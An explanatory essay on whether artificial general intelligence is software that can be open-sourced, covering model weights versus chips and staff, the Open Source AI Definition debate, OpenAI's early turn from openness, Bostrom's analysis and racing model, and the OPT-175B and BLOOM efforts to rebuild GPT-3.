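# Is artificial general intelligence software that can be open-sourced, and what follows for governance?

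## What it means to call AGI software

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, and researchers disagree about whether any existing system meets them. Some writers use a narrower definition. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, reserves the term for a system capable of recursive self-improvement or self-replication. A system might meet the broader definition but not this one if it could do a good engineer's work but played no part in building its successor. The broader definition is enough for most questions about access.

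Many arguments about governing AGI rest on a belief about what kind of thing it will be. The software assumption is that AGI is essentially a program, so whoever has a copy has the capability. A developer could then publish it, a thief could steal it, and nobody could take it back. The rival view, the capacity claim, is that AGI also depends on hardware, data and the organisations that put them to work, so a copy alone gives only part of the capability. A promise of openness, such as the one OpenAI made at its founding in 2015, offers much more if the software assumption is right.

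The case for the software assumption starts from the fact that training produces a file. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, together with a small amount of code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers spend heavily on chips, data and salaries to find those numbers, but anyone who receives the file gets the result without contributing to that spending. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that once a developer publishes the file, anyone can copy and redistribute it indefinitely, and no one can recall it. Licence terms are a weak substitute for a recall. The paper cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Unlike a copied spreadsheet program, AGI could do skilled engineering work, including some of the work for which its new owner would otherwise have to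 hire people, so on this view the file would supply much of the know-how the owner lacks.

A defender of the capacity claim can grant nearly all of that, including that the file is easy to copy and impossible to recall. But the file does nothing until chips run it, and the quality of a current system's work depends partly on how much computation it gets while working. Someone with a copy also has only that version, while the laboratory that made it still has the staff, data and chips to produce the next one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose AI systems "software programmes", and also estimates that the data, specialised labour and computing power needed to build a leading one from scratch cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. Both statements are true. The two views disagree about how much of the capability someone gets by copying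 the file.

### The ingredients

Building a current AI system starts with training code, which is ordinary software that people write. The code specifies the model's architecture, which is how layers of simple calculating units are arranged to pass information along, and a procedure for adjusting the connections between those units. The strengths of these connections are called weights, and they are useless before training.

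Data turns them into something useful. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the code runs the model on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The examples come from across the internet, and workers have to collect them, remove duplicates and harmful material, and often label them before they can be used. In post-training, developers then refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good outputs. This stage takes less computation but a great deal of labour, although artificially generated data has begun to replace some of it.

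Using a finished model is called inference, and it also requires chips. The developer pays to train a model once, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used. This matters more than it used to because, since about 2024, developers have built "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and do better when they have more computation for those steps. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, a model called s1 scored substantially higher on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when the experimenters let it compute for longer. Two people with the same weights but different numbers of chips may therefore have systems of different ability.

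Further software, called the harness or scaffolding, surrounds the model and manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. A model by itself produces outputs from inputs, but with a harness it can browse the web, run a program, read the error message and try again. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. Bengio and colleagues observe that some scientific advances made with AI, such as the discovery of more efficient algorithms, owed more to integrating models well with such software than to the power of the latest model.

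Finally, a model depends on the skill of the staff who decide what to train it on, alternate between post-training and testing until it meets its specification, and fix problems users find after release. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of this skill exists only inside laboratories, because the developers of most advanced models publish little about how they make them. That secrecy somewhat supports the capacity claim, though secrets can leak and skilled employees can resign.

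### What a copy carries

These ingredients differ sharply in what it costs to give them to a second party.

| Ingredient | Cost of providing a second one | Can two parties use the same one at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Data | Almost nothing to duplicate the files; a great deal to collect and clean them afresh | Yes, where the law allows it |
| Weights | Almost nothing | Yes |
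| Harness | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Chips for training | The price of another set of chips, plus power and buildings | No |
| Chips for running | The same, on a scale that grows with use | No |
| Staff and know-how | Years of hiring and practice | No, though people can write part of it down |

Many parties can use the same code, data and weights at once, whereas chip time and engineers' hours spent on one party's work are unavailable to others. A developer that releases its weights loses only its exclusive access to them.

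Some qualifications weaken the contrast. A party that owns no chips can rent them if it has the money and the supplier's consent. Many projects also depend less on one enormous data centre, because developers can now split a training run across several sites. And a capability can spread without anyone copying the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which may be a closed model that the developer can only query. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but because of it, keeping the weights secret protects less than one might expect.

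Both views so far assume a single system that somebody might copy, but *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that general intelligence would take the form of an expanding collection of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. Task-focused tools would automate AI research piece by piece, and improvement would happen across the whole collection rather than inside one self-modifying agent. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) says that the "C" in "comprehensive" plays the role of the "G" in AGI. If AGI arrives this way, there will be no single file to publish or steal, and a leak will expose only a component. Large language models have since combined translation, programming and conversation in one set of weights, so a single file now carries more than his scheme would suggest. But companies also sell those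 models as parts of larger systems, with tools and other models attached, which fits his proposal better.

### Why "open source" fits a trained model badly

Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which is text that other programmers can read. A compiler translates this text into the program that the machine runs. The translation is mechanical, so anyone who has the source code can produce the program, and can change it by editing the source code and compiling it again.

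Under a "copyleft" open-source licence such as the GNU General Public License, first released in 1989, anyone may copy and change a program provided that they pass on the same rights and the source code with it. Hatta argues that this condition had force only because the source and the running program have a fixed relationship that an outsider can check. Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, is among the projects that have put much work into making this check routine through "reproducible builds", in which anyone who starts from the same source and tools obtains a program that is identical to the last bit.

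A trained model breaks the relation. Its training code is readable, but the code does not contain the behaviour. The behaviour is in the weights, and these offer no line that states a rule which a reader could look up and delete. Hatta lists seven things that jointly determine a model:

- the training code;
- the dataset;
- the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each adjustment;
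- the random numbers actually drawn during training;
- the software tools underneath, down to compiler versions;
- the hardware;
- the weights that result.

He argues that an outsider cannot rebuild the model from only some of these. If the developer publishes only the weights or only the code, no one can even confirm that the weights came from the procedure the developer describes. Users also cannot audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it.

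Hatta's argument is sound for rebuilding and checking a model, but using one takes only the weights and some code to run them. People also constantly change weights without reading them, through fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples. Özcan and colleagues note that this takes little money or effort and can remove a developer's safeguards, sometimes without the user intending it. Published weights are about as opaque as a compiled program but much easier to alter. Hatta's argument is therefore a reason not to call such a release open source, but it does not weaken the fear that a release gives people a working capability.

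Hatta considers exact rebuilding a difficult engineering problem but not an impossible one. One team he cites reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and replaying the sources of randomness. He concedes that, at 2026 prices, demanding full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model from most actors would be pointless. This expense probably matters more to the dispute over AGI than the technical obstacles do. Anyone with an ordinary computer can compile most published programs, but even if a developer disclosed everything used to build a frontier model, nearly all readers would lack the chips to rebuild it.

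In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, tried to settle what the term should mean for AI. Its Open Source AI Definition carries over from software the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. A developer who wants the label must release the complete code for training and running the system, the parameters (including weights) and "data information". Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release all of the data.

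How much of the data a developer must share depends on its legal status. Under the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share data they may freely redistribute, but for data that is public or for sale they need only say where others can get it. If nobody may pass the data on, as with patient records, the developer must describe it fully enough that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. Volunteers who tested the definition passed five models or model families, including Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups. They failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, which anyone could download, because of missing components, unsuitable licences or both. Such models are better described as open-weight, because the developer publishes the weights but usually not the training data or the full training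 process.

The main objection came within days, when Kühn (2024), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, complained that a developer can earn the label while withholding training data, which leaves the public unable to reproduce the process that built the system. He blamed the Open Source Initiative's unwillingness to publish a definition that no existing system could meet. Hatta reports that parts of the Debian community think most of the approved models would fail Debian's own rules for what it distributes. The Initiative answers that training data is not source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its data. It adds that requiring all of the data would confine open-source AI to the small niche where the law lets data circulate freely.

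The Initiative seems right about modifying a model, since fine-tuning requires the weights and some code, not the original training set. Its critics seem right about studying one, since finding out whether someone planted misleading examples in the training set requires the set itself, and a description is a poor replacement. Kühn himself acknowledges that weights are "philosophically much more complicated" than a compiled program and its source, and he expects a good answer to take at least a decade. Neither side's preferred rule mentions chips. The definition requires that a "skilled person" be able to understand the release, but not that they be able to pay for a training run.

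### Build, run, run enough

Saying that somebody "has" AGI may mean that they can build it, run a copy, or run enough copies to matter. The software assumption is much more plausible for some of these meanings than for others.

Building AGI from scratch takes every ingredient in the table, and the two sides largely agree that the first builder will have needed chips, data and staff in large quantities. They disagree about whether a published copy would help the next builder. It might, as a teacher for distillation or as a source of engineering labour, but the next builder would still have to obtain the chips.

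Running a copy takes the weights, a little code and hardware with enough memory to hold the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk but not in an ordinary laptop's working memory. How much hardware AGI would need is an open question. Drexler compared the human brain with machines that perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and saw substantial reason to think that affordable hardware could already support superintelligent-level computation at more than human speed. If he was right, the capacity claim is much weaker here. The largest open-weight models so far are evidence against his view. Anyone may download Kimi K3, for instance, but few can run it.

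If a party's chips perform C operations per second and each working copy of the model needs c, the party can run about C/c copies. Publishing the weights gives everyone the file but does not increase anyone's C, though it may lower c over time as outsiders find more efficient ways to run the model. The value of c also varies because a reasoning system does better with more computation per answer, so the owner of a fixed stock of chips has to choose between more copies and more capable ones.

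The number of AGI copies someone needs depends on what they want to do with them. Someone who wants one dangerous piece of knowledge, such as a way to make a pathogen more transmissible, might need only one copy, running on rented chips for a few days. A government that wanted AGI to take over the work of its research institutes would need enough data centres to run many thousands of copies all year. An open release could therefore give the person seeking dangerous knowledge nearly everything they lacked, while the government would still lack most of what it needed.

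## OpenAI's promise of openness, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep AGI from belonging to any single company, and at first they planned to do so by giving their research away. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI regardless, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Musk explained the case for openness in an interview that year, saying that if everyone has AI powers, no person or small group can have an AI "superpower".

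*Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) announced the laboratory on 11 December as a non-profit with $1 billion in commitments from donors. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

The founders promised less openness than OpenAI's name suggests, and they intended from the start to be able to hold some things back. The announcement encouraged researchers to publish, but it did not commit OpenAI to publishing everything or to releasing AGI itself. It said that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the text that Conn (2015) copied for the Future of Life Institute the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. The version now on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely". Three weeks before the announcement,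 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

The idea that sharing spreads power owes much to ordinary open-source software. If the owner of an open-source program turns against its users, they can copy the code and carry on without the owner. But copying the code only gives people good software to run, and does not stop anyone else from running a harmful AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, answered this concern in March 2016 by arguing that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Perhaps they could, but if capability depends on chips, publishing code will not make people's capabilities about the same.

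### The unscrupulous actor with overwhelming hardware

Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that a careless team will beat a careful one in any even race because it skips the testing. Safety therefore depends, in his view, on the careful team having a head start, which open publication removes. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his colleagues an email from someone who cited the post and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger.

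Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied the same morning with his own summary of Alexander's worry. It has four premises:

- AI goes through a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise in ability once it reaches some threshold;
- a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one;
- OpenAI publishes everything it knows;
- someone unscrupulous has access to an "overwhelming amount of hardware".

Sutskever accepted the argument that if OpenAI shared its science, someone could easily build an unsafe AI whose abilities would then grow rapidly. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

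The argument depends on the software assumption, or something close to it. Sutskever's villain already has the chips and lacks only the method, which OpenAI's publications supply. If the method also depended on the skill of particular staff, or on data that OpenAI never released, the villain would still have years of work ahead.

Sutskever's argument also depends on hardware being scarce. If a published system could run on any laptop, a bad actor would not need an "overwhelming" amount of hardware, and every careless person with a laptop would be a threat. The threat he describes comes instead from the few governments and companies that own enormous numbers of chips. The obvious candidate was Google, which OpenAI's founders had set out to counter. In July 2017 Sutskever guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, the processors used to train models, while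 OpenAI had 600. On those figures, Google was the company best placed to exploit OpenAI's published work.

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* after Musk sued, alleging that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI offered the email as proof that Musk never understood the mission to include open-sourcing AGI. The exchange is fair evidence that he did not object in 2016, although a one-word reply sent within minutes does not show how much thought he gave the matter.

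Critics focused on Sutskever's remark in the same email that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* took this to mean that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. The email supports that reading for the early years. But Sutskever's stated reason for closing later was safety, and he gave it privately, long before OpenAI had a product to protect.

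### Bostrom's analysis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took up the same question at length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017. He treats openness as a set of separate choices, in which a developer can be more or less open about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

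In the near term he favoured nearly all of them. Publication lets more people use what already exists, at little cost. He expected the effect to be positive but small, because researchers had already made so much public.

Over a longer period, openness also changes the incentive to invent. A company that cannot keep an idea to itself may earn less from it and so spend less on research. But other incentives would remain. Original research keeps a company's staff skilled enough to use other people's ideas, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publication builds their reputations. A company may also own a complementary asset, something a new idea makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach its own difficult ore and profits even if every rival copies the technique. A software firm can likewise give away a program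 and charge for advice on using it.

His examples of complementary assets include factories, distribution networks and brands, but not computing power, which also seems to fit the definition well. A company with huge data centres loses little by publishing its methods, since few rivals can use them on the same scale, while a company with few chips gives away most of what it has. In 2016 Google had huge data centres and OpenAI had few chips, so OpenAI had more to lose from publishing than Google did, even though it had promised openness.

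Bostrom considers three ways openness might affect two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good.

Openness might speed up AI development. Nick Bostrom thinks this effect would be modest, and that whether it is good or bad depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today have a strong interest in getting AI's benefits early. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about speed.

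The second route, a closer race, worries Bostrom most. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. A leader with close rivals cannot easily pause. If a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works, a team that stops to do this work may lose its lead to one that does not. The leader would also risk its lead by adopting safety measures that reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept that handicap for a while.

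Bostrom agrees that a closer race makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, which is the benefit Musk wanted, but he doubts that having many AIs would protect anyone. If many developers work from the same published code, their systems may all contain the same flaw. He also fears technologies in which attack is easier than defence, such as an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and very expensive to stop. The more independent actors have such a technology, the more likely one of them is to use it.

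The third route is outside scrutiny, which favours openness. A laboratory can fool itself more easily about the safety of its AI than about the AI's abilities, because it gets more objective feedback on abilities. Outsiders may correct the error, and they may care more about safety because it benefits everyone, not just the developer.

Bostrom tentatively concludes that developers should be open about safety techniques and goals, and more cautious about science and code as advanced AI approaches. A project might start open and close at the right moment, as Sutskever had suggested. But Bostrom argues that if a laboratory can close whenever it likes, its openness doesn't assure anyone that it will share advanced AI.

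Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, replied to both Alexander and Bostrom with a compromise. She thought papers were safer to publish than code, because even a skilled reader can struggle to reproduce a result from a paper. She considered it extremely unsafe to release all the code needed to run an AGI, since anyone with enough computing power could run it. She suggested publishing only the code for the system's objective, so that the public could see what it aims at. This would work for a system whose aims someone had written down. It would reveal little about a language model, because the model's basic training objective is to predict the next piece of text and its behaviour depends on its weights.

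### The race in numbers

A small mathematical model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) underlies the worry about competition. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI and avoids disaster with probability *s*.

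In a model with two teams that know each other's capabilities, a team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers its rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.5 and *e* = 1. If the leader chooses a safety level above 0.4, the follower can and will win while still taking some precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose published code raises the follower's capability to 0.8. The leader then chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

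Lower enmity helps a great deal. With the original lead of 0.4 and *e* = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8. The follower could still overtake, but only by cutting its own safety below 0.4. That is no better than accepting defeat, which is worth half of 0.8. If the lead is *d*, the general rule for two teams is

*s* = *d* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Publishing code reduces *d*, which makes the race more dangerous. A believable promise to share the benefits reduces *e*, which makes it safer. Sutskever's reading of "Open", with shared benefits and private science, would reduce *e* without reducing *d* if rivals believed the promise. Bostrom suggests ways to make such promises more believable, including having developers own stock in one another. He returned to the question of ownership in a 2025 proposal.

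The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because the model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that safety precautions always slow development. In some versions of the model, the danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, even if nobody learns anything that helps to build AI, which is awkward for advocates of openness. Bostrom cites this as a reason for some caution about openness about capabilities, which he otherwise values because it helps society prepare.

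### The bill for computing

At first, OpenAI's leaders thought that progress in AI depended mainly on new ideas. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He said that talented people produced such ideas, and that massive clusters of computers helped but played "a less important role".

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, and attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. In the past a large cluster could run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors. As a result, he estimated, the smallest cluster needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI was then training a system to play the video game *Dota 2*, and each experiment used more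 than 1,000 processor cores, even for a simplified version with one player on each side.

A month later he asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run. He thought OpenAI could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", though eighteen months earlier he had imagined a villain who was dangerous because of overwhelming hardware.

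OpenAI says its leaders began to calculate in early 2017 how much computing AGI might need, and estimated that it would cost billions of dollars a year. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. OpenAI published this account while fighting Musk in court, and it had a motive to make its change of course look unavoidable. But Sutskever's emails from 2016 and 2017 predate the lawsuit and show the same change of mind.

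Musk and the other founders agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company, then fell out over who would control it. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, emailed Musk that OpenAI might be helping Google for free by working in the open. Large companies, he wrote, could copy any published advance almost at once and apply it at scale. He added that "algorithmic advances alone are inert without the scale to also make them scary". According to OpenAI, Musk forwarded the email and called it "exactly right". Musk left the board that February.

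Karpathy's email combines the two views of AGI. In it, published methods spread easily, in line with the software assumption, but only the owners of large clusters can do much with them, in line with the capacity claim, so publication helps those who are already strong. Musk had raised a related fear in July 2017, after reading about China's plans to lead the world in AI. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, calling this a possible reason to change course.

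In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. A month later it created OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the non-profit that could take private investment but capped investors' returns. OpenAI's draft announcement set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their investment.

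The cost of hardware, which ran to billions of dollars, gave OpenAI a commercial reason for secrecy in addition to the safety one. A company that owned scarce chips could publish its methods and make its money from the chips. But OpenAI rented much of its computing, and in December 2018 Altman was arranging to move it from Google to Microsoft. Its methods and models were most of what it could offer investors. From then on, the safety and commercial arguments both favored secrecy, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced any later decision.

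### If code is not the bottleneck

Bostrom said it was unclear whether code would be the bottleneck, and that the answer would determine who gains power from openness.

If hardware is the bottleneck, equal access to code makes computing power more important, and influence over AI follows existing wealth and political power. He saw some merit in this, because he thought computing power was fairly widely distributed and a single company seemed less likely to acquire most of the world's supply than to stumble on a crucial algorithm. But Sutskever's guess about Google's 100,000 GPUs suggests that computing power was already quite unevenly distributed among those trying to build AGI.

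If ideas are the bottleneck and chips are already plentiful, openness helps small groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a formula. If each researcher finds a key idea at a rate of *r* per year, then *n* researchers working together for *y* years find it with probability 1 − e<sup>−*rny*</sup>. The probability that they find all *k* ideas they need is that probability raised to the power *k*.

If *r* is one in a thousand and *y* is ten years, a lone researcher has about a 1% chance of finding any given idea, and a team of 20 has about an 18% chance. If three ideas are missing, the team is about 6,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If others have published two of the three, the team is only about 18 times as likely to find the last one. Openness therefore makes the lone researcher a far more serious competitor, but the formula leaves out hardware. If AGI needs a large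 cluster, a lone researcher who cannot afford one still cannot build it, even after finding the last idea.

The worry about racing still applies, but only to the part of a lead that comes from code. In the example with two teams, suppose that a team's capability is the sum of a part from code and a part from chips. If the leader's 0.9 is 0.5 from code and 0.4 from chips, and the follower's 0.5 is 0.2 from code and 0.3 from chips, publishing the leader's code cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1. If the leader has 0.2 from code and 0.7 from chips, and the follower has 0.1 and 0.4, publishing the code cuts the lead only to 0.3. With *e* = 1, the chance of disaster after publication is 90% in the first case and 70% in the second.

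Scarce chips also limit the number of competitors. Bostrom argues that a large enough pool of competitors will contain at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each competitor independently has a one in ten chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 27% with three competitors and 96% with thirty. Publishing code cannot raise the number from three to thirty if only three can afford the machines. But it can narrow the gaps between those three, and a developer with even one close rival risks losing its lead if it pauses.

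The need for hardware most weakens Musk's hope of giving everyone AI powers. Bostrom notes that free software has an equalising effect only for people with the hardware and skill to use it. The case for openness about safety techniques and goals hardly changes, because a rival can adopt a safety technique, or learn that it would share in the benefits, whoever owns the most chips.

He discusses openness of code, algorithms and data, but not the publication of trained weights, which has since become the main way developers release large models. Recipients of published weights don't have to pay for training, as they would with code alone, so publishing weights also reduces the advantage of having more hardware. His concern about a closer race therefore applies more strongly to weights than to code, even if he was wrong to expect computing power to be widely spread.

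## Rebuilding GPT-3 from a published paper

When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, it still published a paper explaining how the model worked. That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released an imitation of the same size, 1.5 billion weights, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own in November. Gokaslan later said that a high-school student could do the same with enough money and the training code published by the chip maker Nvidia. In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy trained a model of about the same quality in a day, on one rented machine, for $672.

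GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI's paper gave the architecture, the main training settings and the mixture of text, but the company kept the weights private and sold access over the internet. Anyone else who wanted the weights of such a model had to train one themselves, using the published methods.

Two well-documented models of about GPT-3's size appeared in 2022. Meta trained OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3 and published its engineers' 114-page logbook. BigScience, an international research workshop started by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer.

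| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after GPT-3 | About 23 months | About 26 months |
| Chips | 992 Nvidia A100s | 384 Nvidia A100s |
| Final training run | About 2 months | About 3.5 months |
| Staff | A core team of roughly 11 | Hundreds of contributors, most of them part-time |
| Hardware trouble | At least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones | 1–2 GPU failures a week |
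| Instability in training | Repeated | One brief episode |

### Two training runs

Unlike OpenAI, Meta knew from the start that the method worked, could copy most of GPT-3's settings, and had chips a generation newer. By rough estimates, the computing for the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3.

The run was still difficult, as *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes. All the chips work in step on one model, so one failure can stop the whole job. The engineers then had to find the faulty machines, remove them and resume from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. They took more than 100 machines out of service in two months. *OPT-175B*, a summary of the run, calculates that the cluster did useful work only 52% to 59% of the time. Without interruptions, the computation would have taken about 33 days.

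Training also went wrong when the machines were working. The loss, a measure of the model's errors, should fall during training, but sometimes it rose sharply. Zhang and colleagues recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. They chose the checkpoint by watching internal signals that tended to go wrong along with the loss. They also tried a simpler optimisation method, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

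*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, gives further examples from the logbook. A bug in the code that split the model across chips spoiled some early runs. Later the team abandoned its eleventh series of runs, which was full-scale, and began a twelfth with different settings. Meta had given the team 1,024 GPUs for three months, and according to the logbook, leaving them idle cost $2,500 an hour, so there was little time to test each decision. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, later gave a talk about the project. Its abstract, circulated by Fu (2023) in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, includes the admission that the experiments would look "rather haphazard".

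BLOOM's final run went much more smoothly. *BLOOM* (2022) mentions a software bug and a shortage of disk space that stopped work for five to ten hours at a time, but the loss spiked only once and soon recovered. Per chip, Meta's hardware failed about three times as often, so some of the trouble in the logbook probably came from its cluster.

BigScience had also learned from earlier failures. Its trial models of 104 billion weights had broken down beyond recovery on older V100 chips. The team suspected the number format, float16, which cannot represent very large values, so some calculations overflow. Switching to bfloat16, which is less precise but covers a much wider range, solved the problem, but it required a newer chip that supports the format, the A100.

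### How close they came

On average, OPT-175B performed about as well as GPT-3 on standard language tasks when neither model saw any examples first. Zhang and colleagues found that the two models performed roughly equally on ten tasks, OPT-175B did worse on three, and both gave erratic results on another three. OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at detecting hate speech but produced more stereotypes. When given an instruction, it tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. Meta considered it too early to use the model commercially.

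Yang, a scientist at Amazon, gives a harsher verdict in the slides *GPT-3/ChatGPT*. Yang asks why "all of the public reproduction of GPT-3" failed, and puts the quality of the training text first among the possible reasons. OpenAI had used a classifier, a small program trained to recognise good text, to throw out low-quality pages, while Meta and BigScience had not. OpenAI had described this filter in an appendix to its paper, so outsiders could read about it, but they had no way to tell how much it mattered.

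BLOOM is a less direct test of replication because BigScience wanted a model for many languages. BigScience trained it on 46 languages, and English made up less than a third of the text. Fluent speakers chose the filter settings for each language, a lot of work that a developer copying GPT-3 could have skipped. BigScience could redistribute only 223 of the 498 parts of the training data, so another team could not download the full set and retrain the model.

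### What the paper left out

Zhang and colleagues say that earlier publications generally omit the work of rescuing an unstable training run. They suspect this is because developers cannot afford to repeat a run to find out which of their improvised fixes mattered. If so, secrecy only partly explains what the publications leave out, and OpenAI's own staff may not have known which of their decisions GPT-3 depended on.

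Papers also tend to report only the resources used in the final run. Zhang and colleagues estimated that OPT-175B's total carbon footprint, including experiments and downtime, was about twice that of the final run. BigScience estimated that BLOOM's final run caused only 37% of the project's computing emissions. Meta AI warned in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that experiments can take ten times the resources of the final run. A budget based on a paper's headline figure would therefore be too small.

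Meta and BigScience also copied a mistake when they followed OpenAI's recipe. In March 2022 researchers at Google's DeepMind showed that models like GPT-3 were too large for the amount of text they had learned from. By their formula, a model of about 15 billion weights could match GPT-3 with a third of the computation if it trained on about four times as much text. Meta had already finished training its model. BigScience was in the middle of training BLOOM and could only add some extra text at the end.

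The two-year delay makes the rebuilding look slower than it was. Meta's project took about three months once it started, and DeepMind needed only seven months after GPT-3's publication to train a better model, Gopher. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 but had reached only 20 billion weights by February 2022. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, concludes that access to computing was the main obstacle. That is convincing for EleutherAI and universities, but it does not explain why Google, which had plenty of chips, took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Google seems to have been slower than DeepMind to see what larger models could do.

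### Know-how and the capacity to absorb it

DeepMind was already training large language models when OpenAI's paper appeared, so it could act on the paper quickly. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named this advantage in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it depends on what the firm already knows. Bostrom gave this as one reason for companies to keep doing research even when they cannot keep the results to themselves.

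Published code can make up for some of this capacity. By one rough estimate, if OpenAI had released its training code, EleutherAI would have finished its 20-billion-weight model about two months earlier, while Meta would have saved only two weeks because its engineers could write most of what they needed. On this thin evidence, releasing code helps a weak team more than a strong one, if the weak team has the chips it needs.

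Tacit knowledge is harder to publish, because people learn it by doing and cannot easily write it down. An example is the sense of when a fluctuation in the training loss will pass and when to stop the run. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They found that the designers relied heavily on judgement, which newcomers acquired over years of working beside experienced colleagues.

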